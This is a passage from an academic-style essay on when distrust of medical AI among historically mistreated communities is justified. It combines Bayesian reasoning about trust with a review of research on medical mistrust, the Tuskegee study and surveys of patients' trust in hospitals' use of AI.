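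The most important case is the mistreated patients and the good new tool. They would refuse the tool whether it was excellent or dreadful, so their distrust fails the causal test. It also fails the accuracy test, because the tool deserves more trust than they give it. But it may pass the evidence test, because they may not have heard of the audit, or may have heard of it only from a hospital that has misled them before. If so, their distrust is justified distrust, meaning that the evidence they have supports it, whether or not the system later proves untrustworthy.

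This result assumes that the patients distrust the tool itself. If they distrust the hospital, and it still treats them badly, that distrust can pass all three tests. A patient may distrust both without separating the two, and a survey question about "AI at this hospital" would not separate them either. If the hospital has reformed, its past conduct still caused the distrust, but the distrust no longer reflects how it behaves. Whether such distrust passes the causal test depends on how quickly we expect people's attitudes to change after an institution does.

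Now suppose that a software fault makes the new tool misread blood pressure. The patients' distrust has become accurate, but the fault did not cause it. Philosophers call such situations Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who described justified beliefs that are true only by luck. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, make the same comparison for trust that is justified but not warranted in the causal sense, and think that such trust has little practical interest. That conclusion may hold for the doctors they mainly have in mind, but extending it to distrust in harmed communities would be a mistake, because people there often have excellent evidence about an institution and almost none about its latest software.

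Ferrario and Loi illustrate the reverse problem with a doctor who stops checking a medical AI's outputs because a new feature displays summary statistics about its training data. They count this as warranted trust but also as overtrust, because the statistics do not justify giving up the checks. They point out that trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, and that a causal link between them does not determine the right level of trust. If a patient's confidence in the tool rises from 10% to 12% because its accuracy has risen from 60% to 90%, the patient has responded to the improvement but is still far too distrustful.

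Ferrario and Loi's ideal is trust that is both justified and warranted. This is a sensible goal, but a patient who falls short of it isn't always at fault. She can be expected to respond to her evidence, but whether she also passes the other two tests depends on how much the hospital has let her find out.

### Good and bad reasons for misplaced trust

Bioethicists have sorted misplaced trust in medical AI by asking whether a person trusts or distrusts a system, whether the system is trustworthy, and whether the person has a good reason. This gives eight possible cases, which the triage tool can illustrate:

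| Attitude and object | Good reason | Bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts a trustworthy tool | An independent audit covered patients like her | The tool is convenient |
| Trusts an untrustworthy tool | It agreed with expert guidelines on the occasion she checked | She saw an advertisement |
| Distrusts a trustworthy tool | It gave one recommendation that conflicted with expert guidelines | She is prejudiced against the developer's religion |
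| Distrusts an untrustworthy tool | Its developers left patients like her out of the training data | She is prejudiced against the developer's religion |

A person who trusts a good tool because of an audit, or distrusts a bad one because of missing training data, has both the right attitude and a good reason for it. Someone who trusts a good tool because it is convenient has the right attitude but a poor reason. She comes to no harm this time, but the same habit would lead her to trust a bad tool. Someone who distrusts a good tool is usually the one who suffers, because she goes without its help. If her reason is prejudice, she may also wrong the tool's makers.

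The hardest case to classify is distrust of a trustworthy tool for a good reason. One odd recommendation is a good reason to reject that recommendation, but not everything else the tool produces. A history of mistreatment by the hospital is broader evidence because it concerns how the hospital behaves in general, including how it will use the tool. If the tool and its use are in fact good, the resulting distrust can still fairly be called "misplaced", but that label describes the outcome and is little evidence of how well the patient reasoned.

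### How past treatment counts as evidence

A simple calculation shows how two people can reason identically and reach very different levels of trust. Suppose that a patient keeps count of the occasions on which she could tell whether the hospital had kept a commitment to her, such as phoning with a test result or bringing pain relief when a nurse had promised it. Before her first visit she has no idea how often the hospital keeps its commitments, so she treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. Statisticians call this starting point a uniform prior. If the hospital then keeps *k* commitments out of *n*, the probability she should give to its keeping the next one is

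(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

This is the proportion she would get by adding one imaginary kept commitment and one imaginary broken one to her record. The additions stop her from becoming certain after a single visit, and they matter less as her experience grows.

A Group B patient for whom the hospital has kept 4 of 10 commitments arrives at an estimate of 5/12, or 0.42. A Group A patient for whom it has kept 9 of 10 arrives at 10/12, or 0.83. Both started from the same prior and used the same formula, so the whole difference comes from how the hospital treated them, and a leaflet about the benefits of AI does not address that.

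If the hospital then improves and keeps its next ten commitments to each patient, the Group B patient's estimate rises to 15/22, or 0.68, and the Group A patient's rises to 20/22, or 0.91. The Group B patient has changed her mind much more, but she still trusts the hospital less than the Group A patient did at the start. To reach that starting estimate of 0.83, she would need 30 kept commitments in a row, including these ten. So if Group B's trust still lags after a year of good service, a manager cannot conclude that the group is ignoring the evidence.

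The formula gives a late phone call the same weight as an operation without consent, although the operation is much stronger evidence of what the hospital is capable of. It also covers only the patient's own experience, but what happened to her relatives is evidence too, as long as she counts each incident once, no matter how many of them describe it.

It can also be reasonable to start from a prior that isn't uniform. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think the right default attitude depends on the social and political climate, and that untrustworthiness is common between privileged and less privileged people where there is oppression. On that view, a Group B patient could reasonably start below 0.5 on her first visit to the hospital.

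Her record also affects how she interprets ambiguous events. Slides on mistrust from OHSU (2022), a medical university in Oregon, describe a family that takes a clinician's absence from a family meeting as a sign that staff are giving them the "run around". Clinicians miss meetings for many innocent reasons, so the absence alone would be weak evidence. But the slides note that past and continuing injustice can give families good reasons for mistrust. Still, if a family begins to count every ambiguous event as a broken commitment, no amount of ordinary service would change its view.

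Hardin observes that bad experience can lower trust and so reduce a person's opportunities for mutual gain. If the Group B patient avoids the hospital, she will never have the ten good experiences that would raise her estimate to 0.68. Her estimate will stay at 0.42 even if the hospital has become excellent, though she made no error in reaching it.

### Whether an old record bears on a new tool

The hospital could object that its staff kept or broke these commitments, and that the new triage tool has broken none. How tired nurses acted in 2015 may not be evidence of how software that arrived last month will perform. This objection has some merit, and the calculation can account for it by giving the old record less weight. At half weight, for instance, Group B's 4 kept and 6 broken commitments count as 2 kept and 3 broken.

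| Weight given to the old record | Group A now | Group B now | Group A after ten kept commitments | Group B after ten kept commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Half | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Even if the objection is right and the old record is irrelevant, Group B's estimate rises only to 0.50, the estimate of someone with no information, so the group still has no positive reason to trust the tool. Group A also loses its reason for trust, because its confidence came from the same hospital's past behaviour. A manager who tells Group B to forget the past should be equally worried that 80% of Group A accepts a tool it knows nothing about.

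The objection does change how quickly trust can recover. After ten good experiences, the Group B patient's trust reaches 0.92 if the old record gets no weight, compared with 0.68 if it gets full weight. So it matters how similar the old situation is to the new one.

The similarity is close in several circumstances. If developers trained the tool on the hospital's own records, the clinicians' past failings may be built into it. If the same managers decide when staff may override the tool and what happens to complaints, a patient's experience of those managers is directly relevant. The hospital's past conduct also matters if the hospital is the only source for the claim that the tool works, because a patient who has caught it misleading her has reason to discount what it says about the audit.

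The record matters less if an outside body tested the tool on patients from Group B and published the results itself. It also matters less if the broken commitments had little to do with triage, such as promises about parking refunds, or if the hospital has replaced the people and rules responsible. Such a change gives Group B a reason to revise its estimate only if patients can find out about it.

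### How the stakes affect reliance

Two patients who agree about how accurate the tool is may still reasonably make different choices. Let *p* be the probability that the tool's ranking is right. Compared with asking for the nurse, a patient who relies on the tool gains a benefit *B* if the ranking is right, perhaps because she is seen sooner, and suffers a loss *L* if it is wrong. (Here *B* stands for the benefit and has nothing to do with Group B.) On average, relying on the tool leaves her better off if

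*pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as *p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

Suppose the tool is right 85% of the time for everyone, and a Group A patient's loss from a wrong ranking would be three times the benefit, *B*, from a right one. Her threshold is 0.75, so she should rely on the tool. Her average gain is 0.85*B* − 0.15 × 3*B*, or 0.40*B*. For a Group B patient, the loss might be nine times the benefit, which raises her threshold to 0.90. She would lose an average of 0.50*B* by relying on the same tool, so she should ask for the nurse.

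The loss from an error could easily differ between the groups. When the tool underestimates how sick a Group A patient is, she tells staff that she is getting worse, and someone checks on her. If staff tend to dismiss Group B's complaints, the same error may go uncorrected for hours. An auditor who compares error rates would find them equal and might expect both groups to accept the tool equally often. But patients in both groups can correctly believe that the tool is 85% accurate, which makes their trust in its accuracy perfectly calibrated, and still differ in how often they accept it.

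In practice, few patients know the 85% figure. If they use their experience of the hospital as a rough substitute, the two disadvantages compound. After ten more kept commitments, the Group A patient's estimate is 0.91, above the higher threshold of 0.90, while the Group B patient's is 0.68, still below the lower threshold of 0.75. The Group B patient would need 17 consecutive kept commitments in total to pass 0.75 and 59 to pass 0.90.

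The stakes can also favour relying on a doubtful system. If the only alternative is a two-hour drive with chest pain, the benefit of a right ranking is much larger. Once that benefit is three times the loss from a wrong one, the threshold drops to 0.25, and it can make sense to rely on a tool that is wrong more often than right.

The formula applies only to reliance and does not settle what a person should believe. Higher stakes do not make a tool less accurate, but they do affect how much evidence someone should want before making up their mind. Grasswick (2018), in *Understanding Epistemic Trust Injustices and Their Harms*, says that irresponsible trust can include failing to seek evidence as well as ignoring it, and that the standards for seeking it vary dramatically with the stakes. A person may reasonably take a stranger's word about where the cafeteria is but want a second opinion about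 surgery.

A hospital might reply that trust has benefits of its own. Some philosophers think that these can make trust rational, as when trusting emergency doctors helps a patient stay calm while she has little control over what happens. Pamela Hieronymi objects that the usefulness of trusting someone is no reason to believe they are trustworthy. Her objection is especially strong when the party pointing out the benefits is the one asking for trust. Group B's patients might well feel calmer if they trusted the hospital, but that is not evidence of how it will treat them.

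### When institutions leave people without grounds for trust

Justified distrust can greatly harm the person who holds it. *Pernicious Epistemically Justified Distrust and Public Health Skepticism* (Satta and Davidson, 2019) illustrates this with a fictional patient, Lisa, a 34-year-old Black woman in North Carolina, a state that once allowed and encouraged the coerced sterilisation of poor women of colour. Doctors sterilised Lisa's aunt without her consent, and Lisa remembers her aunt's distress. Lisa hopes to have children, so she avoids doctors, even though she has decent health insurance. She has cervical cancer that regular visits to a gynaecologist would probably have caught in time.

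Satta and Davidson argue that the experience of Lisa's aunt justifies some distrust. It is less clear whether it justifies avoiding doctors altogether. Lisa would need some idea of how likely a doctor is to sterilise her today, and the risk may have fallen a long way since her aunt's time. But the loss she fears is enormous, and because she doesn't know she has cancer, she cannot see how much a visit would benefit her. If her judgement is even roughly reasonable, the medical profession has harmed her family twice, first by sterilising her aunt and again through the care that Lisa goes without.

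Satta and Davidson therefore place the responsibility for repair on medical professionals and public health officials. They recommend that health organisations publicly acknowledge what they did, show how their policies and practices have changed, and support members of the harmed communities who want careers in health. Showing how policies and practices have changed most directly gives someone like Lisa new evidence. An apology is weaker evidence, since an institution can apologise without changing anything.

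Grasswick argues that leaving people in this position can itself be an injustice. Philosophers call unfair treatment connected with knowledge "epistemic injustice", and much of their work on it concerns people whom others wrongly refuse to believe. Grasswick focuses instead on people who cannot make good use of what others know. She argues that members of marginalised communities can suffer "epistemic trust injustices" when experts produce powerful knowledge in isolation from them, and when they lack the social conditions needed to trust the relevant institutions responsibly.

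The new triage tool could cause such an injustice even though it is accurate. Suppose the hospital chose and tested it without consulting anyone from Group B, and never told the group how well it worked for them. Group A's patients can base their trust on years of decent treatment. Group B's patients can either accept the tool without good grounds, which would be irresponsible, or refuse it and lose the benefit. The hospital has provided a tool that is useful to both groups but has given only Group A good grounds for trusting it.

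Hardly any patient can assess medical science for herself, but most people have indirect grounds for trusting it. They know that the profession has usually served people like them, and they can expect someone to act if it fails. Grasswick's claim is about communities that lack these indirect grounds, often because of what institutions did. Her notes refer to Native Americans' wariness of genetic research after a lawsuit by the Havasupai, a people in Arizona who objected that researchers had used blood given for diabetes research to study other subjects. Later geneticists with careful consent procedures still faced that wariness, and it was up to them to provide reasons for overcoming it.

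If Grasswick is right, the hospital would be asking Group B's members to trust irresponsibly if it simply urged them to trust the tool. It owes them good reasons to trust it, which it could provide by involving them in choosing the tests, having someone they already trust carry out the audit, and publishing separate results for their group.

Annette Baier suggested checking whether a relationship of trust is morally sound by asking whether people would keep trusting if they knew what the other party was relying on to keep the relationship going. The hospital may be relying on the distance to the next emergency department, or on Group B never learning how badly the old tool ranked them. If so, the group would lose whatever trust it has once it found out. A hospital that could publish the old tool's error rates beside the new one's, and still expect Group B to come for care, would have a much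 better claim to their trust.

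## What research on medical mistrust has found

Group B and its hospital are invented, but researchers have spent decades studying real patients in a similar position. Much of their work starts from the Tuskegee syphilis study. They have tried to establish what causes medical mistrust and how it harms the people who hold it.

### Tuskegee and the wider record

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following about 600 poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, roughly two-thirds of whom had syphilis, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, report that doctors told the men they had "bad blood", gave them hot meals and burial payments, and let them believe they were being treated. Penicillin became the standard treatment in the mid-1940s, but the study continued until 1972, when the Associated Press exposed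 it. Doctors could have known about the study long before then, because the researchers had been publishing their findings all along (*Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events*).

Popular accounts of the Tuskegee study often simplify it. *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis* (White, 2020) notes that Black-run institutions, including the Tuskegee Institute, coordinated the local work, and that some of the men received penicillin. These corrections do not excuse the Public Health Service, which started the study and deceived the men in it.

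Tuskegee was one of many reasons for mistrust. Alsan and Wanamaker report that 75% of Southern hospitals had separate wings for Black and white patients in April 1966. The hospitals desegregated that summer because President Johnson made it a condition of Medicare funding. An adult who read about Tuskegee in 1972 could easily remember the segregated wards. The Indian Health Service, a federal agency, sterilised Native American women and girls. *Towards a More Inclusive and Dynamic Understanding of Medical Mistrust* (Jaiswal and Halkitis, 2019) adds the coercive sterilisation of Puerto Rican women. The Havasupai's dispute over their blood samples shows that researchers could still lose a community's trust after the reforms that followed Tuskegee.

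### Whether news of Tuskegee shortened lives

Alsan and Wanamaker made the best-known attempt to measure how the Tuskegee study affected people who were never in it. They started from the observation that death rates among older Black men had been converging with those of white men in the late 1960s but began to diverge in the early 1970s. The gap between Black and white women did not reopen in this way. They suspected that news of the study had led Black men to avoid doctors.

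To test this, they compared Black men with white men, before and after 1972, at different distances from Tuskegee. They assumed that the news would affect men more if they lived closer and could more easily see themselves in the victims. Economists call this method a triple difference. It can be illustrated with invented numbers for the gap between Black and white men's yearly deaths per 1,000:

| Place | Gap before 1972 | Gap after 1972 | Change |
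|---|---|---|---|
| Near Tuskegee | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| Far from Tuskegee | 10 | 8 | −2 |

The gap near Tuskegee grew by 1, but if it would otherwise have shrunk by 2, as it did elsewhere, the news accounts for 3 extra deaths per 1,000. The real analysis used distance as a continuous measure and covered people aged 45 to 74. After the news came out, it showed that Black men who lived one standard deviation closer to Tuskegee had 1.29 fewer contacts with doctors a year, relative to white men. Their death rate rose by about 3.5% relative to white men's and by about 7% relative to Black women's.

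From these results, Alsan and Wanamaker estimated that the disclosure of the Tuskegee study cut Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.4 years. In 1980, white men of that age could expect to live another 29.55 years and Black men another 25.61. By this estimate, the disclosure accounts for up to about 35% of the 3.94-year gap.

The two economists anticipated many objections, the most obvious being that other things in the Deep South, where Tuskegee is, might have harmed Black men after 1972. They found similar results when they looked only within the South, and when they measured closeness to Tuskegee by how many Black migrants a place had received from Alabama. They also repeated the analysis with other places substituted for Tuskegee, and Tuskegee showed a larger effect than 92% to 98% of them.

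Other features of the study are harder to defend. Alsan and Wanamaker left Los Angeles and San Francisco, where most Black residents of the West lived, out of their analyses of distance from Tuskegee because distance did not seem to work well as a measure there. Their evidence about mistrust itself comes from a single survey in 1998, 26 years after the news. Black men nearer Tuskegee were more mistrustful that year, but one survey cannot show that they became more mistrustful because of the news.

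The Incidental Economist's *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* calls Alsan and Wanamaker's paper impressive but describes the absence of an effect in Black women as its biggest limitation. Alsan and Wanamaker's explanation is that women had met doctors when they gave birth, so one terrible story would change their opinion less. Similarly, in the previous section's formula, one broken commitment lowers the estimate from 0.50 to 0.33 for someone with no record to go on, but only from 0.92 to 0.85 for someone who has seen ten commitments kept.

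The explanation works only if those earlier encounters were good. Alsan and Wanamaker assume they were, which is strange given that doctors in that period were sterilising women without their consent. They also cite the 97% of American births that took place in hospitals by 1960, but a woman who was 60 in 1972 was 48 by then, so the figure is weak evidence of where she had her children.

The economist Robert Kaestner reanalyzed the data in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (2024). He accepts that the Tuskegee study could plausibly have created mistrust, but concludes that Alsan and Wanamaker relied on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods and provide no credible evidence that it raised Black men's mortality. *Econ Journal Watch*, which publishes critiques of other economists' work, published his reanalysis and invited Alsan and Wanamaker to reply, according to Marginal Revolution's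 *Econ Journal Watch, new issue* (2024). Kaestner's conclusion does not show that the effect was zero, but it does mean that the loss of 1.4 years is not an established fact.

### Knowledge of Tuskegee and present discrimination

Even if news of the Tuskegee study kept men away from doctors in the 1970s, it might not explain why Black Americans trust medicine less today. If it did, people who knew about the study should be more mistrustful than people who did not. Brandon, Isaac and LaVeist (2005) tested this in *The legacy of Tuskegee and trust in medical care*, a telephone survey of 277 Black and 101 white adults in Baltimore. Black respondents were more mistrustful of medical care, but they were no more likely than white respondents to know about Tuskegee, and knowing about it did not predict mistrust. The researchers concluded that the difference probably came from broader historical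 and personal experience.

White (2005), in *Misinformation and misbeliefs in the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis fuel mistrust*, argues that Brandon and colleagues miscalculated how many people in each group had heard of the Tuskegee study, and that their survey's result is inconclusive. Most of those who had heard of the study got basic facts wrong, such as whether the researchers had given the men syphilis. Knowledge of the study is also an incomplete measure of its influence. For example, a woman might avoid hospitals because her mother did, without knowing that her mother's reason was Tuskegee.

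*Public trust is earned* (Anderson, Lewis and colleagues, 2023), a later paper co-written by LaVeist, reports an online survey of about 1,000 Black and 1,000 Hispanic adults in July 2021, during the rollout of the Covid-19 vaccines. Black respondents who knew more about Tuskegee were about nine percentage points *more* likely to consider their usual source of care trustworthy. The sample was not random and the lower end of the margin of error was one point, so this is weak evidence that learning about Tuskegee increases trust. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge of Tuskegee is what drives mistrust of doctors today.

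More recent events did seem to matter, though mainly for trust in other institutions. Black respondents dissatisfied with the investigation into the 2020 murder of George Floyd, a Black man, by a Minneapolis police officer were about ten points less likely to consider elected officials in their state trustworthy, but their trust in their own doctors was no lower.

The best evidence on present-day discrimination comes from *Correlates of Patient Trust in Doctors* (Mundy, Judd and colleagues, 2025), a study of 8,500 Black and white Americans with an average age of 73. Participants rated their trust in doctors in general on a scale from 11 to 55 and reported whether they had ever faced racial discrimination while getting medical care. About 17% of Black participants and 2% of white participants said they had. After adjusting for age, sex, education and place of residence, Black participants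 scored 0.40 points lower on trust than white participants. People who reported discrimination scored 4.27 points lower than those who did not.

A rough calculation shows how discrimination can account for the racial gap. Discrimination was 15 percentage points more common among Black participants, and 15% of 4.27 is 0.64, more than the whole gap of 0.40. When Mundy and colleagues included discrimination in their model, the gap disappeared.

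This does not prove that discrimination caused the lower trust. The researchers asked about both at the same visit, and someone who already distrusts doctors may be quicker to see a rude remark as racial. The sample also included only people with a regular place to go for care. It left out anyone whom bad treatment had driven away altogether, which could make the effect look smaller than it is. Other research also links discrimination to lower trust. Quinn and Andrasik, in *Addressing Vaccine Hesitancy in BIPOC Communities* (Black, Indigenous and people of colour), describe a study in which people who had experienced discrimination in health care trusted the flu vaccine less, thought side effects more likely and were less likely to get vaccinated. According to Jaiswal (2019), in *Whose Responsibility Is It to Dismantle Medical Mistrust?*, the literature as a whole now mostly emphasises present-day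 inequality.

A manager who blames the Tuskegee study, which began in 1932, for Group B's refusals can regard them as somebody else's fault, and the hospital cannot undo that history. If patients are reacting to how staff treated them last year, the hospital is responsible and can do something about it.

### What the mistrust scales ask

Researchers mostly measure medical mistrust with one of two questionnaires. The Medical Mistrust Index covers individual providers and the wider system, including hospitals. The Group-Based Medical Mistrust Scale has 12 statements about how doctors and other health workers treat people of the respondent's ethnic group. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Medical Mistrust Among Black Patients with Serious Illness* (Cueva, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) lists all 12 statements and sorts them into three subscales.

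| Subscale | Examples, in paraphrase | Response that raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | My group should be suspicious of modern medicine | Agree |
| Suspicion | Health workers treat my group like guinea pigs | Agree |
| Group disparities | My group gets the same care as other groups | Disagree |
| Lack of support | Health workers sometimes hide information from my group | Agree |
| Lack of support | Doctors have my group's best interests in mind | Disagree |

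Four of the statements are favourable to doctors, so researchers reverse those ratings by subtracting them from 6. They then either add up the 12 ratings, which gives a total between 12 and 60, or average them. Some count an average above 3 as high mistrust.

Suppose a Group B patient who has nothing against medicine fills in the scale. She disagrees that her group should be suspicious of medicine, that they should doubt what doctors tell them, that they cannot trust doctors, that confiding in doctors is dangerous, and that health workers treat them like guinea pigs. These five answers score 2 each, for a total of 10. She agrees that doctors don't take her group's complaints seriously, that they sometimes hide information from the group, and that they have treated her unfairly because of her ethnicity. These three answers score 4 each, adding 12. She also disagrees with the four favourable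 statements, which score 4 each after reversal, adding 16. Her total is 38 and her average is 3.17, so a researcher would record her as highly mistrustful.

Every point that put her over the cutoff came from her view of how doctors treat her group. If that view is correct, the scale has counted an accurate report as mistrust. This also makes it harder to study what causes mistrust. Studies often find that people who have experienced discrimination score higher on this scale, but part of that relationship is automatic, because one of the 12 statements is about having experienced discrimination. Mundy and colleagues avoided this problem by using a separate scale of trust in doctors.

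The choice of scale may help explain why studies disagree about the size of racial differences in mistrust. On Mundy and colleagues' scale, which spans 44 points, Black and white participants were less than half a point apart. Studies that use the group-based scale tend to find much bigger differences, partly because its questions are directly about unequal treatment. Scores may also mean different things in different communities. Jaiswal and Halkitis note that, until recently, nobody had validated the mistrust measures among Latina immigrants.

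### High mistrust among patients with cancer and other serious illness

Al-Hasan, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *Racial and ethnic differences in social determinants of health*, gave the group-based scale to patients with newly diagnosed liver cancer at four health systems in Texas and Florida. Of 1,245 eligible patients, 833 completed the survey. Mistrust was high (an average score above 3) in 14.2% of Black patients, 3.3% of Hispanic patients and 0.7% of white patients. After adjusting for age, gender, education and employment, the odds of high mistrust were 19 times higher for Black patients than for white patients.

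The ratio of 19 is very uncertain because only about two of the study's 299 white patients (0.7%) scored above 3. If two more had done so, the ratio would have fallen by roughly half. Its margin of error runs from 4 to 88. The study supports the conclusion that high mistrust was more common among Black patients, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish how many times more common.

A hospital that looked only at patients who met the cut-off for high overall mistrust would also miss some patients with specific complaints it could investigate. Only 14.2% of Black patients met the cut-off, but 22.6% said that doctors hid information from people of their group, and 20.9% said that doctors did not take the group's complaints seriously. Among white patients, 5.5% and 5.9% said the same, respectively.

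In Cueva and colleagues' study, by contrast, the average score was above the cut-off, at 36.6 in total, or 3.05 per statement. The 72 participants were Black patients with serious illnesses in a Seattle hospital, most of them on very low incomes. The two studies are not directly comparable, since the Seattle patients were in hospital with a range of conditions, but the difference in results is a reason not to treat any one percentage as the level of mistrust among Black Americans.

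Mistrust was only one of several obstacles for the liver cancer patients. In a follow-up survey that about 60% of them completed, 41.6% worried about pain and 37.6% about paying for treatment. Getting to the hospital was difficult for 13.9% of Black patients and 16.1% of Hispanic patients, compared with 3.2% of white patients. Free transportation might help those who had trouble getting there more than a campaign to build trust would.

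### What mistrust costs

Many studies have found that mistrustful patients get less care. Alsan and Wanamaker describe one that recruited 600 Black men from barber shops. Mistrust was the most important factor the researchers measured, and it was associated with two to three times the odds of putting off routine check-ups and tests for blood pressure and cholesterol. Cueva and colleagues report that high scores on the group-based scale are also associated with less cancer screening and lower Covid-19 vaccination rates.

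Some beliefs associated with medical mistrust are false and dangerous. In a Commonwealth Fund interview, the psychologist Laura Bogart described a 2016 national survey of Black Americans in which 40% believed that someone was withholding a cure for HIV and 33% believed that the standard drugs, which keep people with HIV alive, were poison. In another study by Bogart and colleagues, HIV-positive Black men who held such beliefs were less likely to take their medicine as prescribed.

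Most of this evidence is correlational. A clinic that treats Black patients rudely may also be hard to reach and slow to offer appointments, so its patients could mistrust it but miss screenings for those other reasons. Alsan and Wanamaker tried to provide causal evidence, and believed their study was the first to do so with a natural experiment. Since Kaestner disputes its central result, the claim that mistrust shortens lives rests largely on correlations and common sense. The common-sense argument is fairly persuasive, because a person who refuses an effective drug does not get its benefits, but it doesn't show how many deaths mistrust causes.

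### Whose problem mistrust is

Public health researchers usually call mistrust a "barrier" to care. This locates the problem in patients, so the response tends to be to try to change their minds. Jaiswal and Halkitis object to describing mistrust as a "cultural barrier", as though it were a trait of people of colour. They call this framing "problematic and likely racist" because it leaves the people whom institutions excluded to overcome the results of that exclusion. They would instead treat mistrust as something that unequal institutions create and sustain.

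The argument became more pressing with the Covid-19 vaccine trials, which struggled to recruit Black participants. In *Trustworthiness before Trust*, Warren, Forrow and colleagues (2020) describe many Black Americans' lack of trust in health care as "deep and justified". They argue that it is up to clinicians, investigators and drug companies to give Black communities convincing evidence that they are trustworthy. This standard is hard to meet because there is so much evidence to the contrary.

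In *Is Trust Enough?*, the philosopher Wilson (2022) finds the question "Why don't Black people trust vaccines?" insulting because it assumes that something is wrong with Black people rather than with the conditions they live in. Wilson argues that even sympathetic explanations of distrust fail to capture the harm that medicine has done. Warren and colleagues hope that trust will follow once institutions deserve it, but Wilson doubts that trust is the answer to the problems Black patients face. For example, a doctor who dismisses a patient's pain has wronged her whether or not she trusts him afterwards.

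Low vaccination rates can also reflect poor access rather than mistrust. Quinn and Andrasik point to an unfair distribution of Covid-19 vaccine doses and to clinics that people could not easily reach. Someone who never had a convenient chance to be vaccinated may trust the vaccine completely.

Jaiswal and Halkitis still acknowledge that mistrust can harm patients. They list its associations with worse management of HIV, cancer and diabetes, and they accept that the consequences may be similar whether a person's mistrust rests on fact or falsehood. They disagree with the barrier framing mainly about who should act.

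One of Cueva and colleagues' interviews supports both views. A seriously ill patient was using a CPAP machine, which helps a person breathe by keeping the airway open. A respiratory therapist set it up, behaved oddly, left, and came back to adjust something. The patient did not know what she had done and feared that she could use the machine to do harm. About an hour after the therapist left, the patient took off the mask and unplugged the machine. If the therapist was only correcting a setting, the patient gave up useful treatment unnecessarily, which is the outcome that worries researchers who speak of barriers. But a leaflet about the safety of CPAP machines would not have addressed the patient's fear of what the therapist might do with this one. The therapist could have prevented the episode by explaining what she was adjusting.

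Calling mistrust a "barrier" is therefore defensible as a description of what happens to patients, but it doesn't help much in deciding how to respond. It also makes researchers less likely to ask whether the mistrust is warranted.

The critics' position also has a gap, because making institutions trustworthy takes years and a patient who believes that HIV drugs are poison needs the truth today. The government deceived men in Tuskegee, which helps explain why someone might believe this, but the belief is still false. A doctor who respects the patient will say so, and will be more persuasive if the clinic has treated the patient well.

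### What carries over to AI

Some of these findings should apply to AI in hospitals, because the same institutions will be using it. If present treatment shapes trust in doctors more than knowledge of Tuskegee does, a patient's recent experience of a hospital will probably affect how she reacts to its triage tool. Whom people mistrust also matters. Jaiswal, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *PrEP-related medical, structural and institutional mistrust*, studied young gay and bisexual men's views of medicine that prevents HIV infection. Most participants did not think their own clinicians were part of any collusion between government and drug companies. A patient might similarly trust her nurse but distrust the company that sold the hospital its software.

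The findings on the harms of mistrust apply less well to AI. People who avoid doctors miss care that is known to work, but a patient who declines a triage tool and sees a nurse instead is worse off only if the tool is better than the nurse for patients like her, which has to be tested. Mistrust of doctors may not even lead to mistrust of AI, since some people turn to chatbots because a doctor has dismissed them.

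Personal experience is also much poorer evidence about software than about doctors. Mundy and colleagues' participants could report discrimination because they had noticed it in a doctor's tone or a refusal to prescribe. The Black patients whom the cost-predicting algorithm passed over for extra care had no such signs, and they never met the white patients who had the same risk scores but fewer illnesses. A questionnaire about their treatment would not have uncovered the difference. Researchers who adapt a mistrust scale by replacing "doctors" with "AI" will be asking people whether a system treats their group fairly, which most of them have had no way to find out.

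## How harmed communities view AI, and what survey scores can show

Researchers and pollsters have asked many patients whether they trust AI, but few patients can find out whether an AI system treats their group fairly. Some communities with a history of institutional harm view AI more negatively than the majority does, while others view it more positively. The same community can also appear trusting or distrustful depending on whether the question is about the technology or the institution using it.

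### Discrimination, knowledge and trust

*Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) reports a survey of 2,039 US adults conducted in June and July 2023. Respondents were asked whether they trusted their health care system to use AI responsibly and to make sure that an AI tool would not harm them. The four possible answers ranged from "not true" to "very true", and the researchers counted the top two as trust and the bottom two as low trust. They found that 65.8% had low trust in their system to use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust in it to protect them from harm by an AI tool.

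After adjustment for characteristics such as age, race, income and general trust in the health system, people who had experienced discrimination while seeking care had 0.66 times the odds of other respondents of trusting the system to use AI responsibly. Odds are the number of people who trust the system divided by the number who do not. If 36% of people without such an experience trusted it, odds 0.66 times as high would mean that 27% of people with one did. Their odds of trusting the system to protect them from harm were 0.57 times those of other respondents.

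These figures probably understate how much discrimination matters. Bad treatment can lower a patient's trust in the whole health system, which then lowers her trust in its use of AI. Nong and Platt compared people with similar general trust, so their estimate excludes this indirect effect. General trust had the strongest association. People with high trust in the health system had more than four times the odds of trusting it to use AI responsibly.

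Knowledge of AI was not clearly associated with trust. Nong and Platt tested knowledge by asking whether developers can program AI tools to recommend treatments to doctors. People who answered correctly had 1.25 times the odds of trusting their health system to use AI responsibly, but the confidence interval was 0.91 to 1.70, a range that includes no difference. Health literacy, measured by how often people needed help with health information, was not associated with trust either.

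A hospital that responds to distrust of AI with a leaflet on how AI works assumes that people distrust it mainly because they don't understand it. If that were true, people who understood AI better should trust it noticeably more. Patients also can't learn from the leaflet how the hospital will treat them.

The evidence against education is inconclusive. A single true-or-false question is a crude test of knowledge, and the margin of error leaves room for a useful effect. Starting from 34% trust, an odds ratio of 1.70 would mean 47% trust, while 0.91 would mean 32%. A one-time survey also can't show what would happen if people learned more. Nong and Platt recommend both better communication and investment in making health organisations trustworthy, but their results give more support to the investment.

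### Differences between communities

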